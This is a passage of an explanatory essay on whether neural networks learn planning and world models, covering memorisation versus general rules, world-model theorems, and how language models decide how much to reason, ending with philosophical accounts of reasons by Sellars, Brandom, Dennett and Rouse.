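These ideas lead to a testable prediction about the knapsack problem, in which one has to choose the most valuable set of items whose total weight is below a limit. A standard method builds up the answer for one weight limit after another. The essay predicts that a network trained on small knapsack problems will use heuristics that share some features with this method, but won't rediscover the method itself. A commenter expects the network to rediscover it if the network has more layers than the largest weight, because it would then have room for every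 step. One of the essay's authors replied that this result would change their view quite a bit.

### Why training can replace memorised answers

A network can score equally well on its training examples by memorising them or by finding a general rule. Training may still favour the rule, because memorising more examples takes more storage, while the rule takes the same amount however many examples there are.

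Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a network that has to get through a single long maze. It could store every turn or a general method for solving mazes. If the maze has 1,000 turns with two options each, the list of turns takes 1,000 bits. Suppose the general method takes 600. A training process that strongly favours short descriptions would select the general method, even though the network only ever sees one maze. For a maze with 300 turns, it would select the list.

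Gradient descent doesn't compare finished programs like this, but it can produce a similar result. Programmers often add a penalty on the size of a network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts:

loss = error on the examples + λ × (sum of the squared weights)

Here λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose a network has memorised its examples and a general rule is starting to form. Both give the right answers, so the error differs little between them. But each memorised example needs some weight of its own, while the rule covers them all with the same weights. If there are enough examples, the network can be just as confident in its answers with smaller weights, and so a lower penalty, by relying more on the rule. Gradient descent then strengthens the rule, and the memorised answers fade.

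Varma and colleagues (2023) used a difference in efficiency of this kind to explain "grokking", in which a network begins to do well on new examples long after it has mastered its training examples. The delay makes sense if the network learns the rule more slowly than it memorises. There is no reason to expect a switch to the rule when there are very few examples, because memorising remains more efficient, or when the answers are random, because no rule could cover them.

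This supports the idea that training can find latent patterns, but it is much weaker evidence about search. The rule that replaces a table may be a heuristic that the network applies in one pass. The same pressure would produce a network that searches only in cases like the maze, where the shortest general method is a search.

### Few tasks or many

The number of tasks in training matters in much the same way. Suppose a network has to predict the tosses of biased coins, and each coin appears for only a short run of tosses. The network could store the bias of every coin in training and work out which one is being tossed, or it could estimate the bias from the current run alone. The stored list usually gives better predictions after only a few tosses, as long as it includes the coin.

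Here are some invented numbers. The list has an average error of 0.20 per prediction and takes 1 unit of storage per coin. The general procedure has an average error of 0.25 and takes 30 units of storage however many coins there are. Over T predictions with K coins, the totals are

- stored list: 0.20T + K
- general procedure: 0.25T + 30

The list has the lower total if K is below 0.05T + 30, which means fewer than 80 coins after 1,000 predictions and fewer than 530 after 10,000. Greater variety favours the general procedure, but longer training favours the list, because the gains from its better predictions add up while it is stored only once. A network might therefore use the general procedure early in training and replace it with a list later, the reverse of grokking.

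Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) study how the diversity of training tasks affects strategies like these, which a network applies to the examples in its input without changing its weights. Both strategies let the network adapt to a new coin without comparing actions. More varied training can therefore make a network more flexible without making it a planner, a possibility that Hubinger and colleagues' toy model doesn't include.

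### A world model that an observer can extract

A different approach is to ask what an agent must know to succeed. In 1970 Conant and Ashby claimed to prove that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, object that the theorem shows only that, under strong assumptions, the regulator follows a fixed policy. That policy could be to take the same action in every state, so the regulator need not model the system.

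Their own theorem concerns agents that can pursue many goals. The environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, its probabilities don't change, and it is possible to get from any state to any other. The agent sees the current state exactly. It receives a goal and chooses its actions without randomness. A goal may be a sequence of sub-goals, and the number of sub-goals is its depth. The agent counts as competent up to depth n, with failure rate δ, if for every goal of that depth or less

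P(agent succeeds) ≥ (1 − δ) × P(best possible agent succeeds)

If the best possible agent succeeds 60% of the time and δ is 0.1, this agent must succeed at least 54% of the time. The requirement is only about results, so how the agent was built or trained doesn't matter.

Richens and colleagues prove that an observer can work out the environment's transition probabilities from such an agent's choices. Suppose that a robot's grip on a cup succeeds with probability p = 0.3, and an observer wants to find p by asking the robot. The robot has to press one of two buttons and then try to grip the cup ten times. If it presses the left button, it achieves its goal only if at most r grips succeed. If it presses the right button, more than r must succeed. The observer varies r and looks at which button the robot presses:

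| r | Chance of at most r successes | Chance of more than r | Better button |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 97% | Right |
| 1 | 15% | 85% | Right |
| 2 | 38% | 62% | Right |
| 3 | 65% | 35% | Left |
| 4 | 85% | 15% | Left |

The best possible robot changes buttons at r = 3, which would happen only if p were between about 0.26 and 0.36. With 100 tries instead of ten, that range would be about 0.01 wide. The observer doesn't need to watch the robot grip anything, because the robot's first press shows which outcome it treats as more likely.

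A less competent robot gives less precise information about p. At r = 2, the wrong button still has 62% of the right button's chance of success, so a robot with a failure rate of 0.4 is allowed to press it. The robot could switch at r = 2 or r = 3, so the observer has to accept a wider range for p.

For a goal depth of n, the theorem guarantees that the estimate is off by no more than

√( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

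When p is 0.5, the bound has these values:

| Goal depth, n | δ = 0 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.24 | 0.33 | 0.75 |
| 100 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.22 |
| 1,000 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.07 |

An agent that does only a tenth as well as the best possible agent on goals with a thousand steps must still contain quite an accurate model of its environment. Rare events are an exception. If an event has a probability of 0.001, even perfect performance on goals with 100 steps guarantees an estimate of that probability only to within about 0.004, four times the probability itself. An agent can therefore be very competent even if its model contains almost no information about rare events.

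Agents that care only about the next step don't need a model in this sense. Richens and colleagues prove that an observer can learn nothing about the size of the transition probabilities from an agent that is perfect at goals it must achieve immediately. Such an agent only has to know which action is most likely to work. Similarly, a simple rule is often enough for the forager when each choice stands alone.

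The theorem requires competence at every goal in a family, which real agents rarely have. Richens and colleagues tested what happens without it in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. Their trained agents failed completely at some goals of every depth, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. The models the researchers extracted were still accurate on average, and the average error fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n, as in the theorem. This is encouraging, but the environment was very small.

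### Randomness, hidden states and patchy competence

Several papers from 2026 relax the assumptions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that sometimes choose at random, as long as their failure rate is below one half. Above that, the robot could toss a coin to decide which button to press. It would always achieve at least half of the best possible chance of success, and its choices would reveal nothing.

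Cifuentes also shows that simpler goals are enough for agents without randomness. The observer can ask the robot to choose between a run of successes and a run of failures. With p = 0.3, one successful grip is more likely than four failures in a row (0.30 against 0.24), but less likely than three (0.34). From a perfect robot's answers to these two questions, the observer can tell that p is between about 0.28 and 0.32.

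The extension to partial observability, where the agent can't see the full state, is weaker than it first appears. The goals are still about the true states, even if the agent can't tell when it has reached one. There is no time limit, so an agent can do as well as possible on these goals by making the right first choice and then moving at random until it has made enough attempts. Cifuentes calls the result somewhat counterintuitive and points out that it might fail if the agent had to hurry. If the goals were about what the agent observes, it wouldn't need to know the underlying world.

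Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, deals with hidden states more directly by asking what an agent must remember. Suppose the two-patch forager is standing between the patches, where everything looks the same whichever patch was last rich, and has to bet on which is rich now. With a 5% chance of a swap, a forager that remembers which patch was last rich will be right 95% of the time. One whose memory is the same in both cases can be right only half of the time on average, so it loses 47% of the success it could have had. A forager that loses less than that must have a memory that distinguishes the two cases at least some of the time.

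Nayebi proves this in general for average performance over a set of bets, which is a more realistic requirement than competence at every goal. The agent need not know exact probabilities, however. A forager that thinks the left patch has a 60% chance of food and one that thinks the chance is 90% will both bet on food. They would choose differently only if offered another option, such as a lottery ticket that wins 75% of the time. Theorems of this kind can therefore show that an agent represents a distinction only if doing well at one of its tasks depends on it.

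*What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) considers agents that see only their own history and aren't told which environment they are in. Any information they have about the environment's structure must be in their memory, since it isn't in their input. An animal or a forager that arrives somewhere new is usually in this position.

Competence also tends to be uneven. In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove that for an imperfect agent that considers only the current state and its goal, no fixed failure rate below 100% holds at every depth. Small shortfalls can compound, so an agent that is 99% as good as the best at each of 100 sub-goals may be only 37% as good at achieving all of them in a row. Lu, Wu and colleagues therefore propose checking an agent's knowledge one transition at a time. A shopping agent, for example, may depend heavily on knowing what happens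 when it logs in, but hardly at all on knowing what happens on most other pages.

For transitions that pass the check, Lu and colleagues obtain tighter limits on the error. With p = 0.5, n = 20 and a failure rate of 1%, the error is at most about 0.03, whereas Richens and colleagues' formula gives 0.16. But the check requires the true probability as an input, so it can confirm that an agent's choices fit a known part of the environment but is less useful where nobody knows how the environment behaves.

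### Containing a model and planning with it

Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, observes that researchers use "world model" for learned simulators, video generators and systems that predict the results of actions, and that one can even view a policy as implicitly containing a world model. The theorems are about this last sense, which is the weakest. Richens and colleagues say their proof shows that the agent's policy encodes a model, but not that the agent uses the model to plan.

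If selection has given the jellyfish the best possible threshold for fleeing, a biologist who knows the payoffs and how strong touches usually are could use that threshold to calculate how common predators are. The jellyfish never makes this calculation. Likewise, an observer could reconstruct a complete world model from an agent that stores an answer to every either-or question, even if the agent doesn't contain that model in a form it could use to plan.

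Such an agent would need a lot of storage, however. An environment with 20 states and five actions has 2,000 transition probabilities. With 100 values of r for each, the agent would have to store 200,000 button presses. Storing the probabilities and working out which button to press would take far less space, so the pressure against memorising gives some reason to expect a usable model. It gives only limited reason to expect search, because once the robot knows p, it can choose a button with a single comparison.

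Richens and colleagues also suggest that their theorem could explain how abilities such as planning and imagination arose in nature, without appealing to special factors such as uncertain food supplies or complex social groups. This seems too quick, because the theorem shows what an animal must know if it is good at a wide range of long tasks, but doesn't show that selection would favour such an animal. A simple animal with few tasks may do better without these abilities.

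### Looking inside networks

Many internal procedures can produce the same choices, so researchers also look for models and plans in a network's activations, the values it computes on its way to an answer. They usually train a simple probe to read a feature from the activations, such as the position of a piece on a board. They then alter the activations as if that feature had changed and check whether the network's behaviour changes to match. Richens and colleagues warn that it can be unclear whether a model found with a probe belongs to the network, to the probe or to both together. Altering the activations helps because it tests whether the network uses what the probe found.

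Bush and colleagues (2025) found evidence of planning in an agent trained to play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. Richens and colleagues cite this as one sign that agents trained without an explicit model may still learn to plan. Sokoban fits Hubinger and colleagues' conditions well. Looking ahead helps because levels vary, there are many possible sequences of moves, and a box pushed into a corner is stuck there. This single result is therefore weak evidence about networks trained on tasks where a bad move is easy to undo.

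Arithmetic seems to work differently. Nikankin and colleagues (2024) found that language models do arithmetic with many heuristics. For 48 + 58, for example, one heuristic might favour answers that end in 6 and another might favour answers from 100 to 109. Only 106 satisfies both. A network with many such overlapping heuristics can answer sums it has never seen, so correct answers to new problems don't show that it has learned the method taught in schools.

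Vafa and colleagues (2025) report models that predict orbits but lack Newtonian structure. Orbits can be described without a theory of gravity, as Kepler showed when he described planets' paths as ellipses decades before Newton explained them. A network that only has to predict an orbit can do well by extending the curve, but it would need something more like Newton's law to answer other questions, such as how the orbit would change if the planet's sun became heavier. The finding is compatible with the world-model theorems, because they apply to agents that can achieve many different goals by acting, and predicting orbits is one narrow task without actions. It also agrees with Nayebi's conclusion that an agent's tasks determine which distinctions it must represent.

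Some of the most suggestive evidence for an inner optimiser comes from networks that learn from examples in their input. A commenter on *Clarifying mesa-optimization* describes experiments by Garg and colleagues (2022), who trained a 12-layer network to do this. When a small neural network generated the examples, the 12-layer network predicted further outputs about as well as a small network trained on those examples for 5,000 steps of gradient descent, and better than averaging the most similar examples would have. In related work by Akyürek and colleagues, a probe could partly recover the weights of a linear model from a network's activations. It apparently did so more successfully in later layers, which suggests that the network may refine its estimate from layer to layer.

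One co-author of the essay considered this evidence inconclusive, and there is some reason for caution. If each layer carried out one step of gradient descent, 12 layers would carry out only 12 steps, so the network must have some shortcut that reaches a similar result. The shortcut could be a faster method of optimisation or a well-tuned heuristic for this family of problems, and we can't tell which from the quality of the predictions. In either case, the network is fitting a model to data, but it would also have to compare possible actions to count as a planner.

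## Do language models know when a problem calls for reasoning?

A language model is a neural network that generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Many recent models generate reasoning, which their developers call "thinking", before they answer.

Google, which makes the Gemini models, gives this example of a problem that calls for a lot of thinking: find the sum of all whole-number bases b greater than 9 in which 17 divides 97. A model might write that 17 in base b means b + 7 and 97 means 9b + 7, which equals 9(b + 7) − 56. So b + 7 must divide 56. Since b is greater than 9, b + 7 can only be 28 or 56, so b is 21 or 49, and the sum is 70. Another of Google's examples, "Where was DeepMind founded?", needs no such steps.

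Customers pay for the extra text and have to wait for it. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, says its models may generate from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens, which it bills at the same rate as the answer. If a model reaches the customer's token limit while still reasoning, the customer pays but gets no answer. In an example from Anthropic's *Steering thinking*, a guide to the company's Claude models, 312 of the 348 tokens in a response were used for thinking.

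### How much of the work the written steps do

Reasoning is worth doing only if it improves the answer. De Sabbata, Sumers and Griffiths (2024), in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, give two explanations of how it might. First, writing more lets the network reuse its layers, whatever the text contains. Second, the text can hold intermediate results, as the 56 does above. The paper also cites studies that cast doubt on whether models make effective use of the steps they write. In one of these, Turpin and colleagues found that a model's explanation can leave out what led to its answer.

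A researcher can test this by altering a step, such as changing the 56 to 54, and letting the model continue. The remaining steps then lead to 78 instead of 70. If the model answers 78, it is relying on the text, but if it still answers 70, it has either detected the mistake or found the answer another way.

Making a model write more reasoning can also show whether the reasoning affects its answers. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) tested this with some very easy questions, and one leading model got more of them wrong when it wrote more. So the reasoning affects the answer at least sometimes, but this doesn't show that the answer follows from the steps as written. Outsiders can rarely check this in the leading commercial models, because OpenAI doesn't release the raw reasoning and Anthropic returns at most a summary.

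### Who sets the effort

In autumn 2026, a person, a separate program or the model itself may determine how much a model reasons, and most products combine these.

ChatGPT's users can choose how much the model reasons. OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* lists levels from Instant through Medium and High to Extra High, and a Pro option for the most difficult tasks, though cheaper plans include fewer of them. Programmers building on OpenAI's models have a similar setting that runs from "none" to "max". OpenAI suggests "none" for jobs such as classification, and the second-highest level only when the programmer's own tests show a clear benefit.

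A router is a program that reads a request and decides which model or mode should handle it. OpenAI introduced one with GPT-5 in 2025, but many users found it opaque and OpenAI soon added manual modes, the technology news site The Decoder reported in *ChatGPT users can now toggle Auto, Fast, and Thinking modes*. OpenAI later moved the automatic option into a settings menu, but with GPT-5.5 it still let Instant switch to Thinking for more complex requests. As of late 2026, Business customers have a setting that controls whether Instant does extra thinking automatically.

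Anthropic mostly lets Claude choose whether to think before each reply in a conversation. The customer sets an effort level, which Anthropic calls soft guidance. At "low", Claude skips thinking for simple tasks. At "high", the default, it almost always thinks, and at "max" it always does. Google's Gemini models also adjust their reasoning to the complexity of the request by default. OpenAI's models use fewer tokens on simpler tasks within each effort level.

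An effort level therefore works rather like the cost term in the value of computation. A customer who chooses "low" in effect increases that term, and the model still has to judge how much thinking is worthwhile. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) notes in the guide to its testing software that GPT-5.6 models treat the effort level as a ceiling, so even at a high level they may do no reasoning on a prompt they judge easy.

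Some of the most capable models can't skip reasoning completely. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* says that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't accept "none" as a reasoning setting, although several of the company's cheaper models do. Customers can't switch thinking off in Gemini 3.1 Pro either, so the main decision for all three models is when to stop reasoning.

### A reward for reasoning that helps

De Sabbata and colleagues made one of the early attempts to train this judgement directly. They gave each piece of reasoning a reward modelled on the value of computation:

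reward = log P(right answer | question and reasoning) − log P(right answer | question) − γ × log(number of tokens)

The first two terms measure how much the reasoning raises the probability the model assigns to the right answer. The last term penalizes length, with γ set to 0.1. The model supplies the probabilities itself, so training doesn't require a second model as a judge.

For example, suppose the model gives the right answer a probability of 30% on a hard question and 90% on an easy one when it answers at once. With invented figures for three pieces of reasoning, and natural logarithms, the rewards would be:

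| Length of reasoning | Hard question: probability of right answer | Reward | Easy question: probability of right answer | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 tokens | 45% | 0.11 | 95% | −0.25 |
| 100 tokens | 90% | 0.64 | 97% | −0.39 |
| 400 tokens | 95% | 0.55 | 98% | −0.51 |

On the hard question, reasoning for 100 tokens earns the highest reward, because another 300 tokens improve the answer too little. On the easy question, the shortest reasoning earns the most.

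Training goes in rounds. The model generates four pieces of reasoning for each question, and the researchers discard those that lead to a wrong answer. If all four fail, they show the model the right answer and have it try again. They keep the piece with the highest reward for each question, train the model on these, and start the next round with the improved model. By the end, the model has to judge whether a new question calls for reasoning, and it does so without knowing the answer or calculating any rewards, which avoids the regress of thinking about whether to think.

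Two features of this design weaken its link to the theory. In the easy question above, every reward is negative, so under the theory's stopping rule, the model shouldn't reason at all. But the training loop still keeps the best of the four, which teaches the model to reason briefly but doesn't directly teach it to skip reasoning. The penalty also grows very slowly, with the logarithm of the reasoning's length. Doubling the length adds about 0.07 whether the reasoning grows from 100 to 200 tokens or from 10,000 to 20,000, although the customer's bill rises a hundred times more in the second case. De Sabbata and colleagues report that a penalty proportional to length also worked adequately, but that the logarithm balanced benefit and cost better.

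They trained three small models on questions about science, common sense, arithmetic and logic. For comparison, they used two kinds of prompt and an existing training method, STaR, which keeps reasoning that leads to a right answer regardless of its length. The table shows average accuracy and the average number of tokens generated:

| Method | Phi-2 | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt for an immediate answer | 50.7%, 0 tokens | 55.5%, 0 tokens | 52.7%, 0 tokens |
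| Prompt for step-by-step reasoning | 56.6%, 194 tokens | 63.7%, 148 tokens | 57.5%, 183 tokens |
| STaR | 63.2%, 157 tokens | 63.9%, 120 tokens | 60.1%, 157 tokens |
| Metareasoning reward | 64.7%, 123 tokens | 64.4%, 96 tokens | 60.5%, 114 tokens |

The metareasoning reward cut token use by 20% to 27% compared with STaR, and by about 36% compared with step-by-step prompting. Accuracy was slightly higher than with STaR, but the difference is within the margin of error.

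To check whether models were saving tokens by reasoning less about everything, De Sabbata and colleagues called a question easy if Phi-2 could answer it immediately, and hard otherwise. With the metareasoning reward, Mistral used an average of 125 tokens on hard questions and 32 on easy ones, compared with 149 and 98 with STaR. The other two models also cut their reasoning much more on easy questions than on hard ones.

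So the models did learn to vary their effort. But the questions came from four different collections, and immediate answers were especially poor on arithmetic and logic. A model that had only learned to write more on arithmetic problems would produce much the same averages. De Sabbata and colleagues also tested the models on 57 school and professional subjects that weren't in the training questions. The models generated 29% to 55% fewer tokens than with STaR, at about the same accuracy. Among four subjects the researchers singled out, Phi-2 saved most in macroeconomics (37%) and US history (35%), where reasoning seemed to do more harm than good, and least in chemistry (20%) and mathematics (12%), where it helped. This is consistent with a model that reasons more when reasoning helps, but also with one that has learned a rule for each kind of subject, since the subject of a question is easy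 to recognise.

These are early results from small models that wrote about a hundred tokens at a time. De Sabbata and colleagues did not test the method on models that carry out long tasks with software tools, where misjudging when to think could have much worse consequences.

### Learning whether to think at all

Later methods have the model choose explicitly how much to reason. *Learning When to Think* (Kassenaar, Yang and François-Lavet, 2026) trained a small model to begin each response with a token for one of three modes: no reasoning, short reasoning or long reasoning. The reward favors each mode at a different length, and a hard token limit keeps the modes distinct. Over three training runs, the model answered an average of 78.2% of problems correctly on the MATH500 test set, close to its accuracy before this training.

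The method in *Stable Adaptive Thinking via Advantage Shaping and Length-Aware Gradient Regulation* (2026) has just two modes. The trained model skipped thinking on up to 77.6% of problems in the same collection and thought more often on the much harder problems from a mathematics competition. These two results measure different things, so they can't show which method is better.

It is hard to train a model to switch between thinking and answering directly, because it can settle into always using one mode. If thinking earns more reward early in training, the model thinks more often, gets less practice at answering directly, and becomes even less likely to do so. *Switch-Reasoner* (2026), which trains models that handle both pictures and text, treats this collapse as a central problem. *Ada-RS* (2026) compared training methods on a model that had to choose the right software tool. After training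 on example responses, the model thought about half the time, and at length. After training on pairs of better and worse responses, it thought every time. It thought much less often and stayed accurate only when the researchers filtered the responses before training, using a reward that took length into account.

*AdaThinking-E* (2026) objects that most of these switches reflect what the trainer wanted and do not show that the model understands when to think. The objection seems too broad, since somebody has to decide how heavily to penalize thinking, and training can supply a good trigger just as natural selection did for the jellyfish. But a trainer who also fixes the length of each mode has already made part of the decision for the model.

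The timing of the choice also matters. If the model chooses with its first token, it can use only what it detects from reading the question. *DyCon* (2026) hypothesizes that a model can also infer difficulty while generating text. Such a model could start on a problem, find it harder than it looked, and continue, much as the forager deliberates after a surprise.

### When longer reasoning makes answers worse

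Gema and colleagues looked for cases where unnecessary reasoning made answers worse, beyond wasting tokens. A typical question begins "You have an apple and an orange" and ends by asking how many fruits you have. The answer is always 2. In between, the researchers inserted one to five irrelevant passages, either statements with numbers and probabilities or computer code. There were 2,500 questions for each type of passage.

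They varied the amount of reasoning in two ways. In one, they asked for more or less reasoning, for instance by giving Claude a budget of 0, 1,024 or 2,048 tokens. In the other, they let the model decide how much to reason, collected five responses to each question, and compared the shortest with the longest.

With almost no reasoning, the models correctly answered nearly all the questions that contained misleading numbers. As the reasoning budget grew, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell to between 85% and 90%, and to about 80% when the distraction was computer code. DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell the most. When it chose how long to reason and faced five distracting statements, it was right in 70% of its shortest responses but only 30% of its longest.

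Claude's results are better evidence than DeepSeek's that reasoning causes errors, because the researchers controlled Claude's reasoning budget. When they also controlled DeepSeek's, its drop did not appear, so its longest responses may have been long because the model was already confused. OpenAI's o3, by contrast, stayed fairly stable with the misleading numbers, and with computer code it improved as its effort setting rose.

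Gema and colleagues found that models often considered the simple answer in their reasoning and then returned to the distractions, as if they had to use everything in the question. Similarly, when models had to predict grades from several facts, more reasoning moved them from sensible assumptions to features that sounded relevant but weren't. A few worked examples largely fixed this. Longer reasoning gives a model more chances to find a connection that isn't there, much like using a flexible statistical method with too little data.

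Gema and colleagues designed these tasks to bring out failures, and on standard arithmetic tests the models stayed accurate however long they reasoned. Training may also fix the failures fairly easily. In *Incentivizing Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs* (2025), a model that answers questions about sound at first did much worse when it reasoned for longer. After training that rewarded the quality of its reasoning and penalised overthinking, its accuracy peaked at 77.1% with only 35 to 40 tokens of reasoning.

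The leading models of autumn 2026 are much newer than the ones Gema and colleagues tested, so these percentages may not apply to them. Their developers still treat overthinking as a practical problem. Anthropic advises customers to lower the effort level if Claude has "over-thought" a request, and OpenAI warns that GPT-6 Astra may test a small change to a program more broadly than the task requires. Such guidance suggests that the newest models still put too much work into some easy tasks, but it doesn't show that the extra work makes their answers worse.

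### Too little reasoning

A model can also stop reasoning too soon. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) tested openly available models on questions about what other people believe or intend. Most could not judge how much reasoning a question needed, especially a complex one. No single limit on reasoning length suited every model and task, and results were better with a moderate amount of reasoning that varied with the question. These findings are only partly evidence of too little reasoning, because a model that misjudges the effort needed may also reason too much.

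Some failures that look like too little reasoning may come from starting with a poor approach. Oh and Gobet (2025), in *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)*, discuss a finding by Luo and colleagues that models lose nearly 20% of their accuracy when they start this way, because they seldom recover. Such a model might write thousands of tokens without reconsidering its plan. Oh and Gobet propose that models should assess a task and choose a strategy before they start, but they haven't tested this.

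### Benefit or appearance

Anthropic describes Claude as weighing how complex a request is and deciding whether deeper reasoning would improve the answer. These usually go together, but not always, as some invented figures show:

| Type of problem | Right without thinking | Right with thinking | Gain from thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 95% | 96% | 1 point |
| Moderately hard | 40% | 85% | 45 points |
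| Beyond the model | 2% | 5% | 3 points |

A model that decides how long to think based on difficulty will spend the most time on problems it can't solve. If it instead goes by expected benefit, it will think about the moderately hard problems and either answer the rest quickly or say it can't solve them.

The evidence from learned switches doesn't show whether models can tell which problems reasoning would help with, or only which problems are hard. Kassenaar and colleagues found that their model was more accurate in its brief modes than in its long one, and concluded that it was sorting problems by difficulty instead of choosing at random. *Stable Adaptive Thinking* reports the same pattern and takes it as a sign that the model picks the more appropriate mode. The pattern does show sorting, but if the easy problems go to the brief modes, those modes will be more accurate whether or not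 thinking would have helped with any of the problems.

A problem's appearance can also mislead a model about how hard it is. In Gema and colleagues' counting questions, models wrote longer reasoning when there were more distractions, although the question was just as easy. In another version, the researchers worded trivial questions like famous paradoxes. OpenAI's o3 then did better with more distractions, perhaps because they made the paradox harder to recognise, so the model answered the simple question it was given. Anthropic also notes that the exact wording of an instruction can affect how well it works to change how often Claude thinks.

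A model can reasonably rely partly on how a question looks when deciding whether to reason, since a question full of probabilities usually does need some work, and even a good trigger produces false alarms. The important test is whether the model still chooses well when a question's appearance is misleading about whether reasoning would help.

An experiment could test this by separating them deliberately. The researchers would first make the model answer each question many times with thinking and many times without, and take the difference in accuracy as the benefit. They would then let it choose:

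| Question | Benefit of thinking | If the model responds to benefit | If it responds to appearance |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many fruits are there, with distracting probabilities? | None | Answers at once | Thinks |
| Which day of the week was 4 March 1871? | Large | Thinks | Answers at once |
| A long problem that the model never solves | None | Answers at once | Thinks |

The researchers would have to confirm the second column for each model, since one might have memorized the date and another might solve the long problem.

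A stricter test would change the benefit of reasoning while keeping the question the same, much as researchers test for habits in rats by making the food unpalatable. Suppose a model normally thinks before giving the weekday of a date. Researchers train it further on documents that mention the weekdays of half the test dates, without asking it questions about them. If the model can now give those weekdays correctly at once, thinking about them no longer helps. A model that responds to benefit should stop thinking about those dates but continue thinking about the others, while a model that has only learned to think about questions of that form will treat all the dates alike.

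## Is reasoning more than a better way to predict and act?

In the theory of metareasoning, a piece of reasoning is worthwhile if it improves the agent's choice enough to justify the time and computation it uses. People also judge reasoning by whether it gives good grounds for a belief. If a woman bets on a horse because its name reminds her of her aunt, and the horse wins, her friends won't think she knew it would win. Some philosophers believe that this second standard separates people from all other agents, while others believe that it developed gradually from the first.

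### Knowing and being able to justify

A thermometer is usually right, but we don't think it knows the temperature. In *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind* (1956), Sellars asks what a person has that a thermometer lacks. Suppose Jones reliably says "This is green" when he looks at something green in normal light. Other people can then take his words as a sign that something green is there. Sellars accepts that this gives the words a kind of authority, but argues that they express knowledge only if Jones recognises that authority himself. Jones must know that something green is usually there when he says this in such conditions.

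So nobody can know just one thing by observation, because even the simplest observation depends on general knowledge about which signs are reliable. Sellars concludes that when we credit someone with knowledge, we are placing them in the space of reasons, "of justifying and being able to justify what one says", rather than describing what goes on inside them.

This seems to lead to a regress. Jones apparently needs earlier observations to learn that his reports are reliable, and those observations would have required the same knowledge. Sellars replies that the earlier observations need not have been knowledge when Jones made them. Jones picked up the habit of saying "green" at the right moments as a child, and as an adult he remembers those moments and can cite them as evidence. (The regress of deciding how to decide also ends with a step that nobody reasoned about.) According to the Stanford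 Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sellars thought that people can acquire such habits one at a time through ordinary causes, and that they count as knowing things once they have enough of these habits, connected in the right way. His standard therefore allows knowledge to develop gradually.

The philosopher Robert Brandom built on this to explain what it means to understand a concept. A thermostat responds to cold, and a parrot can learn to make the right sound, but neither understands its response because neither has a practical grasp of what follows from a claim and what supports it. For Brandom (2018), a claim has meaning in the relevant sense because it can serve as a reason and can also need one. Brandom's *Centrality of Sellars Two Ply Account of Observation* describes the difference between the parrot and a genuine observer as one between sentience and sapience.

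Suppose one of two human foragers says, "The left patch is rich." If she understands her claim, she knows that it rules out the right patch being rich, and that having just eaten on the left supports it. Her companion can object that the patches have had time to swap, and she has to answer him or withdraw the claim. A parrot that called "Left!" whenever the left patch had food might be equally reliable, but it could not defend or withdraw its call.

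An agent that deliberates because doing so improves its results has not yet met this standard. Suppose a forager overestimates how often the patches swap, but would leave at the same moment if its estimate were correct. Under the theory of metareasoning, correcting the estimate has no value. In the practice that Sellars and Brandom describe, anyone who stated the estimate should still withdraw it because it is wrong. An agent can satisfy both standards, as people do when they start reasoning for practical purposes and then answer for their conclusions. But it has to treat its conclusions as open to challenge even when they are useful.

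### Reasons that no creature has thought of

Dennett thinks reasons existed long before anything could understand them. Joseph Rouse summarises his account in *The Evolution of Articulated Reasons*. The world before life already had cycles, such as the tides and repeating chemical reactions. Membranes protected some of the chemical cycles from disruption, and arrangements that lasted longer or reproduced better became more common. From then on, Dennett argues, there were reasons living things had the parts they had. He calls these reasons "free-floating rationales" because no creature has to represent them. For example, the rationale for blinking is that it protects the eye.

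On this view, a person who gives a reason does explicitly what natural selection had long done blindly. Dennett accepts that, as far as we know, only people state their reasons and act on them as reasons. But he sees this as a late stage in one continuous history, not as entry into a separate domain.

Rouse agrees that reasoning evolved, but he thinks Dennett finds reasons in nature too early. Organisms other than humans have only one standard of success, which is that they and their lineage continue, no matter how. A lineage may survive by changing its body or its surroundings, or by evolving a quite different way of life. So a behaviour's success doesn't determine what the animal's reason for it was.

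Rouse discusses an exchange between two other philosophers about a prairie dog that dives into its burrow when a child's kite casts a shadow. Robert Cummins described this as mistaking the kite for a predator. John Haugeland replied that one could equally well say that prairie dogs are easily spooked. Turner and colleagues' gullible jellyfish, described earlier, can also be explained in either way. If predators are present a quarter of the time, it is right only about 42% of the time when it flees. It might be too ready to believe that a predator is there, or it might correctly register a moderate risk and be cautious. Both explanations fit the same threshold and the same payoffs. A person can distinguish between them by saying, "I doubt there's a predator, but I'm leaving anyway."

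Honeybees are another example. They navigate by the sun, but a forager will accept in its place a green triangle almost forty times as wide as the sun. Outside an experiment, flying by the sun usually has the same result as flying by any bright patch, so the bee's success doesn't show which it is doing.

Rouse argues that human life adds a second dimension of normativity, a second way to meet or fail a standard. People take part in practices such as cooking, chess and science, each with its own goals. What they do within a practice can succeed or fail by those goals, and they can also ask how the practice affects the rest of their lives. For example, an employee may benefit from letting her boss beat her at chess, even though she fails at the game's own goal of winning.

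Rouse thinks reasons in the full sense arise where practices meet, because claims made in one have to be compatible with claims made in another. A fisherman might profit from telling his customers that he caught the fish this morning and telling the harbour office that he hasn't been out all week. He can't be entitled to both claims, however useful each is.

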